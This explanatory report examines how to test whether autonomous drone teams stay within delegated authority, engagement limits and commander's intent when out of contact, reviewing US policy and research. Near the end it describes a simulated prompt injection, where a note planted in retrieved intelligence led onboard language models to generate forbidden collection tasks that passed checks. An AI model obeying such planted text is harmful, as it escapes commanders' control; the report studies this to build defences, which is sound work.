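# Testing whether drone teams keep to delegated limits and commander's intent while out of contact

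## Background: what a drone team is told before contact is lost, and what policy requires

A drone team is a group of uncrewed vehicles that share a mission and divide the work, so that one may search while another attacks. Armed forces are building such teams to keep operating when jamming, terrain or distance cuts the radio link to the people in charge. Before the link is lost, those people give the team permissions, limits and a statement of the mission's purpose. Checking whether the team keeps to them is part of military test and evaluation, which establishes whether a weapon does what its users need. This is difficult because testers must assess a series of decisions that no human could approve or correct at the time.

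In a scenario from Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (July 2026), a brigade launches a drone swarm at a particular formation of enemy tanks that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. May the swarm now hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation? Suppose also that the enemy jams the link at about this moment, and that the drones come upon an air-defence truck under some trees, with one of the tanks beside it, 400 metres from a village clinic. The truck can shoot the drones down, but it was in none of the reconnaissance pictures and nobody planned for it. The brigade doesn't know it is there and can't tell the team what to do about it.

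### What the team carries with it

In this example, the team has six drones with one weapon each. Its orders start from commander's intent, a short statement of a mission's purpose and desired end state, meant to guide subordinates when orders no longer fit events. Here the intent might be to keep an enemy tank formation from reaching the river crossing before dark and to leave the crossing usable. Commanders used such statements long before drones existed. A lieutenant who finds the tanks already stuck in a marsh can work out from the purpose that an attack would achieve nothing, without waiting for a new order.

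Delegated authority is the set of actions the team may take without asking a human again. The six drones might have authority to change their route, swap tasks and decide which of them attacks first, but not to pick a new target. A human approves targets through engagement approval, a decision to allow an attack on a named target or target group, with any conditions and an expiry time. Here, an officer has approved an attack on the tank formation until 16:00. A no-strike area is a place the team may not attack, usually with a safety margin around it. The clinic has one that extends 500 metres. Mission bounds limit the area, time and number of weapons. They might be a box ten kilometres on a side, an end time of 16:30 and a maximum of four weapons.

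The team may not attack the truck because no one approved an attack on it, even though it threatens the mission and a commander who knew of it might well want it destroyed. The tank beside it is also off limits, whatever formation it came from, because it is inside the clinic's margin. A third vehicle, a tank on its own two kilometres away, is harder to judge. Whether the approval covers it depends on what "the formation" means after the formation has broken up.

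In the truck example, the commander's intent conflicts with the need for approval, and testers can't score the team's behaviour until someone decides which takes priority. The cautious convention is that intent guides the choice among actions the team is already authorised to take and never authorises new ones. Human officers often get more latitude, but they can also explain afterwards how they used it.

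### Losing the operator and losing each other

A team is out of contact when no human operator can send to it or receive from it, though the drones may still reach one another. A partition occurs when the team splits into subgroups that cannot communicate with each other. Either can happen without the other. A jammer may block the long-range link but leave the short-range radios between the drones working, while a ridge may cut the team in two with one half still in contact with brigade.

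Just Security describes several existing weapons that can carry on after losing contact with their operators. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition (a small aircraft that circles until it dives on a target), could pursue a target already selected even if the data connection dropped. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators chose the final target groups on their screens. The drones could then adjust their flight after losing the signal, pick out and rank targets by computer vision, and detonate on impact. Russia's V2U, which Ukrainian intelligence described in 2025, reportedly selects targets without an operator. What the Turkish Kargu-2 did in Libya is still disputed. Its reported use against convoys and retreating troops without a data connection led some analysts to call it fully autonomous, but the manufacturer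 rejects that description.

Most of those cases concern what a single drone does after the link drops, but drone teams are also coming into use. Anduril, an American arms company, markets its Altius drones as able to coordinate in groups under a single operator. According to a 2023 interview with its chief executive, that operator still had to make the final decision on each engagement. This requires either a working link or the operator's approval in advance.

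A test of a team that is out of contact should check whether the team's decisions stayed within its authority, and whether the team as a whole obeyed its limits. The team may exceed a limit even if each drone obeys its own. For example, suppose the team has the limit of four weapons described earlier, and a ridge splits its six drones into two groups of three. Each drone fires the one weapon it carries. Each group can count only its own three shots, so neither detects that the team has fired six.

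Staying outside the margin around the clinic is a vehicle limit, because an observer can judge whether a drone kept it from that drone's behaviour alone. The weapon count is a group limit, because an observer has to look at several drones together to judge whether they kept it. Official policy on autonomous weapons contains a good deal about authority but very little about teams.

### Directive 3000.09 and the lost link

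The United States publishes its policy on autonomy in weapons as Directive 3000.09. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) was the first version, and the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced it. Both cover armed systems from design through testing to use and classify them by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. An operator-supervised weapon also selects its own targets, but it is designed so that an operator can step in and end an engagement. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected, though its software may still find, track and rank those targets and time the shot.

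A weapon's category determines how much scrutiny it gets. Autonomous weapons, with some exceptions, need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons go through ordinary acquisition channels. According to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a Pentagon spokesperson said in March 2019 that no weapon had yet had to undergo the senior-level review.

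The department's 2012 directive required semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to be designed so that, if communications degraded or failed, they would not select and engage any target that an authorized human operator had not already selected. They could still attack a target that an operator had chosen before the link failed, so the rule did not require drones to stop when they lost contact. The ban was also not absolute, because another paragraph of the same directive sent any semi-autonomous weapon that fell outside the policy to the senior officials, who could approve it.

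That sentence does not appear in the 2023 version. The corresponding paragraph now exempts a semi-autonomous weapon from senior review only if none of its modes of operation is intended to function as an autonomous weapon.

The omission arguably changes little. A weapon built to start choosing its own targets once the link drops has an autonomous mode, so it still goes before the senior officials, much as it did under the old wording. Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, goes through the new text almost line by line, commenting on the changes he finds most significant, and does not comment on the missing sentence. That carries some weight because he led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive. He also considers the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon unchanged in substance. A Department of Defense news article from the time quotes an official who called the update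 "a clarification, not a major change."

The loss is larger for testers. The old sentence named a condition and a forbidden result, so a tester could cut the link, put unselected targets in view, and watch whether the weapon attacked one. The new wording depends on what people intend a mode to be, which no trial can observe. A weapon with no autonomous mode on paper could still attack something nobody chose because of a fault in how it handles a dropped link.

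The 2023 text still covers that case, but through a more general requirement. Its definition of "failure" lists communications degradation and jamming among the possible causes, as it did in 2012, and the directive requires systems robust enough to minimize the probability and consequences of failures. But in 2023 the department also explained that minimizing means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting mission objectives. Scharre reads this to mean that nobody expects zero failures. A plain design rule about lost communications has thus been replaced by a standard that is a matter of degree. The directive gives no figure for an acceptable level and leaves the Pentagon's research and engineering chief to oversee work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability.

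### What is left when nobody can answer

The older rule required a weapon to complete its engagements in a timeframe consistent with the intentions of its commander and operator. In 2023, the department added a geographic area and other relevant environmental and operational constraints to this requirement. Scharre takes this to mean that the department cannot field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography. A system that cannot complete an engagement within those bounds must terminate it or obtain additional operator input before continuing.

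In 2012, the policy's alternative to ending an engagement was to "seek" operator input. In 2023, "seek" became "obtain". Scharre does not remark on the change, but it matters for a team out of contact. A drone that called over a jammed radio and heard nothing could arguably have sought input, but it would not have obtained any. Under the 2023 wording, it has to end the attack unless it breaks off for a while and returns to a place where the radio works.

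However, the drones must end an attack only if they cannot finish it within the bounds, and losing contact does not by itself require them to stop. Because the approval lasts until 16:00, the six drones may attack the tank formation at 15:40 without any contact, but not at 16:05. Between those times, their software has to determine whether an attack that starts at 15:58 will end in time and whether the approval still covers a tank that has scattered. It has to decide both according to the commander's intentions while the commander is out of reach.

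The directive also doesn't specify what the drone should do after the engagement ends, such as whether to circle, fly home or turn to another approved target. Engineers have to supply this fallback behaviour, which is what a drone does when it can neither act within its limits nor ask a human.

The wording is even harder to apply to several drones. Neither version has a provision on teams. The obligation to terminate falls on "the system," and the 2023 glossary refers to the department's general dictionary for the term "weapon system." If one drone breaks off because its clock has passed 16:00 and another continues because its clock runs slow, it is unclear whether the engagement is over. If the team is one system, it has failed to terminate. If each of the six drones is a system, as many as five may have complied, and a report that counts drones would show a good result.

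Losing contact also prevents a remote operator from supervising a weapon. The 2023 directive widened the set of operator-supervised weapons that need no senior review. Such a weapon may now defend a crewed ship or base over a network from another location, and it may defend uncrewed vehicles. Scharre points out that the 2012 rule had kept people beside the weapon, where they could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. A distant supervisor can shut it down only over a radio link. Because the definition is based on a weapon's design, the weapon presumably keeps its category when the link drops, but until contact returns the supervisor cannot stop it, and that ability was the basis for the exemption.

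Operating out of contact can still meet the directive's best-known requirement, that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that this judgment does not require manual control. A human must assess the conditions in which the weapon will operate and decide to deploy it, after which it may act on its own.

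A Defense Department official gave a different account in June 2026, in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, saying the directive maintains that a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. The directive's text contradicts this, since it defines a class of weapons that need no operator after activation and sets out how they can be approved. If the official described actual practice, a team out of contact could attack only what a human had approved before the link failed. That rule would be stricter than the written one and easier to test.

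The directive also incorporates the department's ethical principles for AI, one of which calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that show unintended behaviour. When a drone team is out of contact, the means of doing so have to be on board the drones.

### Target groups, unintended engagements and emergent behaviour

Much of this depends on what counts as an operator selecting a target. The 2012 directive used the phrase "specific target group" without defining it. The 2023 glossary defines it as a discrete group of potential targets, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft or formation of enemy tanks. A general class or type of target, such as "any tank of this model", does not qualify. Scharre reports that the phrase had caused considerable confusion, and he regards the definition as the most significant clarification in the directive because it bears on what an autonomous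 weapon is.

It is unclear whether the approval still covers the tanks once they scatter because, as Just Security notes, the department has not made clear how tightly bounded a target group must be. One could argue that the operator selected those particular vehicles and that they remain selected wherever they drive, in which case the swarm is semi-autonomous and within its approval. One could equally argue that the operator selected a formation, so a drone searching the woods for single tanks is selecting its own targets, and the swarm has become an autonomous weapon without the review that such weapons need. Just Security leans towards the second view, at least to the extent of arguing that the search would break the chain of human judgment behind the original approval. Even a good recording of the flight cannot settle which reading is right, so the approval has to specify beforehand what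 keeps a vehicle in the group, for example an unbroken track from the moment of approval.

The directive exists to prevent "unintended engagements." The 2023 definition covers force used against anyone or anything that the commander or operator had not meant to attack, including collateral damage beyond what is consistent with the law of war, the rules of engagement and commander's intent. It drops the 2012 definition's words "resulting in damage." If one of the six drones fires a missile at the air-defence truck and misses, that is now an unintended engagement, where before it arguably was not. This helps testers, because wrong shots are more frequent than wrong hits and take fewer trials to find. Both versions make commander's intent part of the standard for collateral damage, but neither defines the term or gives a method for comparing a drone's conduct with that intent.

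One clause about testing comes closest to addressing the team as a whole. It requires systems to go through rigorous verification and realistic trials, "including analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior." Emergent behaviour is behaviour of the whole that nobody put into the parts, and the six shots under a limit of four are a small example. The 2012 version attributed such behaviour to the effects of complex operational environments. The 2023 version omits that attribution, so it now naturally covers effects that arise between the drones themselves, whether or not the drafters intended this. The clause still requires only analysis, and it gives no method or standard for passing.

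Scharre notes another change that affects how to read a test result. The 2012 directive required testing and training to "ensure" that weapons function as anticipated and stay within their bounds. Since 2023, they need only "provide sufficient confidence" of this, which he calls a softer requirement. It is arguably also more realistic, because no finite set of trials can ensure how a weapon will behave. But applying it requires deciding how much confidence is sufficient, and for which behaviour. The directive has a separate rule on retesting after software changes.

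### The revision ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It gave the Secretary of War (its title for the defense secretary) 90 days to issue an update to Directive 3000.09 and required a review every year after that. The 2012 version of the directive already had to be reissued, cancelled or recertified within five years, so *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), slightly overstates the change when it calls this the directive's first fixed revision cycle. Annual reviews are still much more frequent, and the directive's wording may change between the time the department plans a trial and the time it reports the results.

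The memorandum doesn't mention lost communications, but its general policy bears on them. It requires all AI that the national security agencies adopt to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Controllability means the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. Read literally, this is an ability no human has over a team that is out of contact. Steerability fits lost contact better, because its definition concerns shaping a system's internal behaviour towards given objectives, which people can do before launch. The new directive would have to reconcile the two, perhaps by counting software on the drones as doing the monitoring and correcting. The White House also ordered standardized methods for testing and verifying national security AI, due for internal review within 120 days, and a plan that should include a test range.

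A week later Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of a hurried update. He worried about friendly fire and civilian harm. He also worried that an adversary might manipulate hastily fielded weapons to cause an incident that would make the United States lose its bases or overflight rights in an allied country. He asked six questions, including how the new directive would prevent friendly fire and what safeguards protect civilians in host nations. None of them was specifically about lost links. But jamming is one of the cheaper ways to manipulate a drone team, and an adversary who knew how a team behaves out of contact could choose when to cut its links. Gallego had not received an answer when NOTUS spoke to him the following week.

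Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official responsible for updating the directive under President Biden, told NOTUS that he was not especially concerned, because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. He did think it would be useful for Congress to write into law the human role in decisions about force.

*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes provisions in the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for fiscal year 2027. Systems would have to let human operators supervise them, intervene or terminate their operation, and take manual control through fail-safe mechanisms. They would also have to give their controllers adequate monitoring data and record the data and logic behind target selection. The draft would write the directive's review process into statute and set up a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and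 near misses.

Supervision, intervention and manual control all require a communications link. If lawmakers meant a weapon to offer them throughout a mission, the bill would come close to forbidding attacks out of contact, but if they meant only while the link works, it would change little for a team that has lost contact. A drone can keep the record of target selection without a radio, and testers need something like it to reconstruct what the team decided. The bill would have the Pentagon's operational testing office judge whether weapons function as anticipated. Liang notes that the department had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. The House committee's version was less detailed and left more to the Pentagon. Liang was unsure whether the Senate text would pass the full Congress.

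The 90 days ran out on 3 September 2026. Searches in early December found no reissued directive and no report of one, though the department may have issued one. The Congressional Research Service describes a 2023 law that requires the secretary to notify the defence committees of any change to the directive within 30 days and explain the reasons, so some members of Congress may learn of a new text before the public does. A later law requires a yearly report to the same committees, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* records that Congress has since amended that reporting duty, in a provision headed as a notification of waivers. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Scharre observes that since 2023 any one of the reviewing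 officials can apparently request a waiver, whereas the earlier wording had them ask together.

The Pentagon is meanwhile setting up the organisation that would use such teams. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports on a memo of 30 November that plans a single four-star headquarters for the military's scattered drone efforts, with initial operations by 1 October 2027. The memo's deadlines cover matters such as career fields, acquisition powers and the choice of a commander. Vincent mentions no change to Directive 3000.09, so the latest version known to the public is still that of January 2023. It requires a team that has lost its operator to end any attack it cannot complete within its bounds, and leaves it to the people who send the team to set those bounds.

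## Writing orders and intent so that a test can score them

Suppose a brigade commander gives this order to a team of six drones, each carrying one weapon:

> Between 14:00 and 14:40, attack the group of five rocket launchers now at the quarry, inside the 10 by 10 kilometre box on the map. Release no more than four weapons. The hospital is a no-strike area with a 500-metre margin. Get fresh approval before attacking anything else. The purpose is to keep the launchers from firing on the harbour before a convoy leaves it at 15:00, and to keep the hospital open and reachable by road.

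The last sentence is the commander's intent, and everything before it sets limits. A limit is ready for testing when two people with the same recording of the mission must reach the same verdict on it. Here is one way to get there:

| Clause | Statement to check | What the test must record |
|---|---|---|
| Launcher group | Drones release weapons only at listed launchers, unless the last row applies | Aim point of each release, track of each launcher |
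| Box | Every weapon lands inside the box | Impact points |
| 40 minutes | Every weapon lands between 14:00 and 14:40 | Impact times on one common clock |
| Four weapons | The six drones together release at most four | Every release by every drone |
| Hospital | Every weapon lands more than 500 m from the outer wall | Impact points, surveyed outline of the building |
| Anything else | Before a drone attacks an unlisted vehicle, a human has approved that vehicle | Time and content of each approval |

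Whoever writes these statements has to settle what the order left open. A weapon released at 14:39:30 that takes 50 seconds to fall lands after the deadline. The table applies the deadline to the landing because Directive 3000.09 calls for engagements to be completed in time. The hospital is 120 metres long, so a margin measured from its centre would allow a weapon to land about 440 metres from the nearest ward. A dud uses up one of the four weapons because the order limits releases, not explosions.

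As with the scattered tanks, the order can use unbroken tracking to define which launchers still belong to the group. The commander might list the five vehicles individually, with a rule that removes any vehicle once every drone has lost track of it for more than 20 seconds. A launcher that spends two minutes in a tunnel would come off the list, even if the vehicle that comes out looks identical. A looser rule would keep more launchers on the list but increase the risk of attacking a lookalike.

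### Two clauses in temporal logic

Engineers often write such statements in temporal logic, a notation for what must always, never or previously have happened. A program can then go through a recording moment by moment and work out whether each statement holds. With words in place of the usual symbols, the hospital clause is:

`ALWAYS ( impact(p) → distance(p, hospital) > 500 m )`

The arrow stands for "if, then". At every moment of the mission, if a weapon lands at point p, then p is more than 500 metres from the hospital. The clause on fresh approval also has to look backwards in time:

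`ALWAYS ( release(d, v) AND v not in L → ONCE[10 min] approve(v) )`

L is the list of launchers. If drone d releases a weapon at vehicle v, and v is not on the list, a human must have approved v within the previous ten minutes. The order sets no time limit for a fresh approval, but the formula requires one, so someone has to supply it. Once a team has been out of contact for ten minutes, the clause bans attacks on anything off the list, which is easy to test.

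The formula above doesn't account for a human withdrawing an approval. A stricter version replaces its last part with `(NOT withdraw(v)) SINCE approve(v)`, which holds only if the approval was given and nobody has withdrawn it since. (The time limit would need its own term.) But suppose an officer withdraws an approval at 14:15, jamming blocks the message, and a drone attacks at 14:18. The drone broke the rule if "withdraw" means that the officer sent the message, but not if it means that the message arrived. A test of the drones' software should use arrival. It is still worth running the check both ways, because any difference between the results is harm caused by the lost link.

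*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric* (Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas of this kind for a simulated surveillance team of three aircraft and a ground vehicle. One formula flags an incident when a vehicle enters a sensitive zone and nobody has authorised entry to it within a set period beforehand. The formula doesn't specify which vehicle the permission was for, so permission meant for one would clear all four. A commander may want this, but the order should state that permission for one vehicle covers the whole team.

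Their mission order also forbids building or transmitting "a complete intelligence profile" of a protected site without approval. To make this checkable, they define a complete profile as four kinds of information (coordinates, imagery, communications and access routes) collected within a set period. Rules of engagement could forbid either collecting or transmitting a profile, so they check one version that is violated when all four kinds are collected and another that is violated only if someone also transmits. The definition is precise, but a team would pass if it collected three of the four kinds and something else equally revealing.

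### When the limits hold and the purpose fails

Four weapons can't destroy five launchers, and the table gives no rule for choosing which to attack. Suppose two launchers have already fired all their rockets. A team that attacks the four nearest vehicles may waste two weapons on empty launchers and leave a loaded one free to fire on the harbour. It might also hit a launcher on a bridge 700 metres from the hospital and cut the only road to the hospital. Neither outcome would break a limit. Conversely, if a drone with a weapon left sees the last loaded launcher raise its rockets at 14:41, an attack would save the convoy but break the time limit.

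*Meaningful Human Command* (2026) is optimistic that software can work with commander's intent. It lists intent among the principles of command that apply to machines, whereas a 2020 assessment of whether it applied had answered "Yes and No". It treats intent as a set of objectives and constraints that guide a machine's choices without dictating the method. In its illustrative story, an uncrewed ground vehicle handles an event nobody programmed it for by combining basic actions in line with the intent. The approach still requires an encoding of the intent that a machine can act on, and producing one is most of the difficulty. Entering "keep the hospital reachable" as an objective is easy enough, but specifying how much risk to the road one more launcher is worth is much harder.

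Numerical weights are one possible answer. *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) proposes a way to derive them automatically and applies it to an invented autonomous weapon in two scenarios. The weapon has to balance attributes such as force protection and proportionality, and the example assumes that its sensors already supply reliable scores for both. Weights make the trade-off explicit, and a tester can check that the software applied them, but this check doesn't show whether the commander would have chosen those weights.

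There is also a legal reason to test whether drones fulfil the commander's intent. *Meaningful human command* (2023), an earlier paper with a similar title, argues that weapons separated from their commander in space and time must fulfil the commander's intent so that there is a legal link between the commander and the state that deployed them. A test that covers only the limits would not examine that link.

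### Scoring decisions that have no right answer

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has been working on a related problem in its In the Moment program. According to CSIAC's *Developing Algorithms That Make Decisions Aligned With Human Experts*, the program's premise is that two seasoned leaders may decide differently in the same battlefield scenario. DARPA (2022) therefore set out to measure how closely an algorithm's decisions match those of a particular human, rather than mark each decision right or wrong. The score was meant to predict whether people would trust the algorithm.

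Researchers started with medical triage. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) tested whether language models could be steered towards high or low levels of attributes such as fairness, risk aversion and moral desert (how far a patient's own blame should count). Each scenario has a fixed background, a question and a set of possible answers. In an example from *ALIGN* (2025), a software tool for comparing such models, the decision-maker must choose whom to treat, and a thief has the more serious injuries. A model that hasn't been steered towards any attribute treats the thief first because of the injuries, though some medics would disagree with that choice.

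*Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making* (McVay, de Visser and colleagues) reports results with 64 military medical staff, most of them combat medics. The researchers measured each person's priorities, such as how far they favoured patients from their own unit, then showed them decisions by AI systems that matched those priorities to differing degrees. Participants trusted a system more when it matched their priorities more closely, but the correlation was only about 0.22, so alignment accounted for roughly 5% of the variation in trust. When they had to choose between an aligned system and an unadjusted one, they delegated to the aligned one 85% of the time. Both findings can hold because a small but consistent preference can decide most forced choices.

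Britain's defence laboratory, Dstl, ran trials with the same methods in October 2025. According to Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, the medics reviewed a lead medic's decisions and said whether they would delegate to that person. They learned only afterwards that the lead medic was an AI. The account gives no findings.

These experiments measure whether people would delegate a decision, in line with the program's goal. DARPA's *In the Moment* describes that goal as a theory that predicts decision-making and delegation across domains. But a commander might willingly delegate to software that shares the commander's priorities, and the software might still defeat the purpose of the mission. The program has since moved closer to the case of a team out of contact. *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, by Kitware, one of the contractors, says that the second phase began in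 April 2025 and deals with delegation where no human can step in. It mentions cybersecurity, not weapons, as the new domain.

### A panel of commanders

The fixed scenarios also work well for the six drones. Before the trial, staff choose perhaps a dozen decision points where the team must pick between actions that are all within its limits. For example, at 14:25 the team has one weapon left. A loaded launcher is standing on the hospital's access road, and another, whose load the drones can't see, is driving towards the edge of the box. The team can attack either launcher or wait. Nine commanders read the order, look only at what the drones' sensors would show, and answer separately before the drones fly.

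Suppose six of the nine commanders on the panel would attack the launcher on the road and three would attack the moving one. The most a team can agree with the panel is then 67%, by attacking the launcher on the road. The commanders agree with each other less often than that, in only 18 of the 36 possible pairs. A tester should report the team's score as a share of the 67% maximum, because otherwise a team that always made the most widely supported choice would look mediocre. Attacking the launcher on the road would then score 100%, attacking the moving one 50%, and waiting zero.

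Testers can also learn more from some decision points than from others. If all nine commanders agree and the team does something else, the team has probably misunderstood the purpose. If the commanders split evenly between the three options, testers can learn almost nothing about the team from its choice, and the commander should probably rewrite the order.

The commander who signed the order can answer the same questions as the panel, provided the answers are sealed before the trial so that hindsight can't improve them. One could argue that only the commander's answers should count, because the intent is the commander's, and In the Moment's approach of matching one particular person would suit that view better. But the panel's answers show whether the written order conveys what the commander meant, which the commander's answers alone can't. If nine officers agree with one another and the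 commander disagrees with all of them, it would be unfair to blame the drones for following the nine officers' reading.

Answering a multiple-choice question also differs greatly from flying a mission, where the team may never reach the situation the staff had in mind. Testers can stage some decision points, for example by driving a decoy launcher onto the road at 14:25, and run the rest in simulation. McVay and colleagues report that people's answers to the written scenarios predicted how they behaved in a freer virtual-reality exercise, including the order in which they treated patients, which gives some reason to hope that the simpler format works.

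### Why rule-keeping needs its own score

If a tester averaged all the scores into one number, eleven good decisions could offset bombing the hospital. Separate scores can reveal failures that an average would hide, as Diller, Barnes and colleagues (2026) show in *REBAR*. They split five principles for military AI into 135 observable items and tested a simulated quadcopter that searched for targets such as a mobile radar. The 215 set-ups varied the direction of approach, the concealment, and the number and closeness of civilians. The drone recognised objects well and usually accomplished its mission, but it often marked targets near civilians when it should have held back, even in easy set-ups. The researchers conclude that it should not go where civilians are likely to be.

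Their scoring method can raise a drone's score when it fails an item. Each item has a difficulty rating, and a group of items scores the lowest rating among those the drone passed. In their worked example, a drone passes everything on its first run and scores 30. On the second run it fails the easiest item, so its score rises to 50. Its average is 40, higher than the 30 it would have earned by passing everything twice. A separate confidence figure does fall, from 100% to 83%, so the two numbers make sense only together. For something like the hospital margin, a plain count of violations is safer.

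REBAR's measures resemble the benchmarks that DARPA's ASIMOV (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values) program is meant to produce, which would cover the ethical difficulty of military tasks and the readiness of autonomous systems to take them on. DARPA funded REBAR, but the paper doesn't name a program, so it would be wrong to count it as an ASIMOV result.

Google DeepMind has an unrelated robot-safety benchmark, also called ASIMOV. According to *ARC* (2026), 2025 models, including GPT-5, violated at least 30% of constraints on it when they had to reason about a robot's physical limits, physics and images together. Newer models may well do better, but the result is a reason not to assume that a model will keep to a limit just because its instructions include it.

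### Orders in plain language

So far people have written the list, the box and the formulas by hand. The Pentagon wants software that works from ordinary speech. In January 2026 its Defense Innovation Unit, with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, offered up to $100 million in prizes for an "orchestrator", a layer that translates a commander's intent from voice, text or touch into machine execution (DIU, 2026). The general leading the warfare group wanted operators to use "plain language that expresses desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities." Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* (2026) explains that the challenge followed Replicator, a program to buy thousands of drones quickly that had missed a delivery goal in August 2025. The military had come to see directing mixed groups of drones as a larger problem than buying them.

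The challenge's sample orders show how much a translator has to fill in. Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* quotes one that tells the vehicles to hold position, save battery and await further tasking "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo." The order specifies when the waiting ends, but not what the vehicles may do next. A cautious translation would let them move or report, but a bolder one might permit an attack. Maritime Magazines' *Team Players* gives another example, an order to shadow a vessel at twenty kilometres and avoid radar exposure. If the vessel's radar reaches thirty kilometres, the two instructions conflict, and the translator has to decide which takes priority.

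Under the guidance for companies, such software should work with an intermittent link and perhaps eventually with none. The guidance also calls for displays that prevent "false assumptions of control", which presumably includes showing the operator that a new order has not arrived.

According to The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*, the competition has five phases, and the later ones extend to acquiring and engaging targets. Several defence officials thought that generative AI should only translate commands, not control the drones' behaviour. OpenAI reportedly limited its part to functions such as voice control. This restriction is sensible, but a translator can still widen the target list, for example by turning "the launchers at the quarry" into "all launchers in the box".

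On 19 November 2026 the department said the program had advanced and that it would publish results once the challenge was complete (Newsroom America, *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets*, 2026), so error rates for the competing systems are not yet public.

In a study of civilian drones, *Cognitive Guardrails for Open-World Decision Making in Autonomous Drone Swarms*, Cleland-Huang, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues (2025) told a language model that a missing cyclist had been riding a red bike, showed it a picture of a damaged blue one, and asked whether that bike was relevant. They asked twice and got one yes and one no. A single correct translation of an order is therefore weak evidence that the model will translate it reliably, and testers should run the same order many times, with different wordings and background noise. This costs very little compared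 with flying. The search-and-rescue system that Cleland-Huang and colleagues built also checks its plans for problems such as a flight into prohibited airspace and asks a human to approve them. A team out of contact could not get that approval, so it would have to drop any such plan.

### Separating translation errors from execution errors

Suppose the commander orders that no weapon land within 500 metres of the hospital, but the translator writes 500 feet, which is about 150 metres. To tell whether the translation, the drones or both caused a violation, a tester has to save the machine-readable order and judge the flight against both orders. A weapon that lands 300 metres from the hospital breaks the commander's limit but not the translated one, so the translation is at fault. If it lands 100 metres away, it breaks both limits, and the drones are at fault as well as the translation.

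Some translation errors have no effect during a trial. If the drones stay a kilometre away from the hospital, the flight data won't reveal the 500-foot error. Officers should therefore write their own machine-readable version of the order before the trial, and testers should compare the translator's version with it line by line, even if the flight shows no violations. The team can then fly the same scenario once with each version. Any violation under the officers' version has a cause other than the translation.

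Image recognition errors can also look like disobedience. Diller and colleagues' simulator can replace the drone's own image recognition with the correct identity and location of every object. If a drone attacks an ambulance when it relies on its own cameras but spares it when the simulator labels every vehicle correctly, the problem is recognition. If it attacks the ambulance in both cases, the problem is its decision-making.

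Kekatos and colleagues describe a system whose separate stages make this kind of diagnosis easier. A language model on each vehicle turns the order into a structured task, such as sending a certain aircraft to survey sector B with a certain camera. A format check rejects malformed tasks, conventional software flies the vehicle, and a monitor (software that compares behaviour with a written limit) checks the recorded events. But the format check would accept a margin of 150 metres as readily as one of 500, because both are valid numbers.

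The check also can't tell where a task came from. In their simulation, an adversary planted a note among the intelligence that the team retrieved during the mission, telling the team to split up the forbidden collection on the protected site. The language models took the note for guidance and turned it into well-formed tasks, all of which passed the check. A language model that replans while the team is out of contact repeats the translation, perhaps dozens of times, with nobody to read the results. The drones therefore need to record the text that prompted each task, so that testers can tell afterwards whether the task came from the commander.

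## When limits obeyed by each drone hold for the team, and when they do not

Even when an order has been translated perfectly, someone still has to break it down into a limit for each drone and check that those limits together keep the team within the original order. The order to attack the launchers at the quarry allows the team four weapons, but the team has six drones, each with its own software, and each can enforce only a limit that it can check with what it has on board.

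Let b1 to b6 stand for what each drone does during the mission. Drone i has its own limit, Li, and the team has a group limit, G. The question is whether this statement holds:

`L1(b1) AND L2(b2) AND ... AND L6(b6) → G(b1, b2, ..., b6)`

If every drone keeps its own limit, the team is certain to keep the group limit only if every combination of behaviours that the six individual limits permit also satisfies the group limit, including combinations that never came up in a trial. Staff can often check this on paper, because it depends on how they wrote the limits and not on how well the drones fly. If it holds, testers can judge the team by checking one drone at a time. Otherwise, all six drones can keep their own limits while the team breaks the group limit.

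### Sorting the limits in an order

If no weapon from any of the six drones lands within 500 metres of the hospital, the team has kept the hospital margin, because all its weapons come from those drones. Keeping the margin requires accurate maps and navigation. A drone can obey its limit as loaded and still break the order if its map lacks the hospital's new wing or its position estimate is off by 30 metres. A tester can find either fault by examining that drone alone. The box and the time window also hold for the team if each drone obeys them, provided the clocks are accurate.

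Other kinds of limit don't carry over by themselves:

| Group limit | Example | How obedient drones can break it |
|---|---|---|
| Total | The team releases at most four weapons | Each drone stays within its own limit of two, and the team releases twelve |
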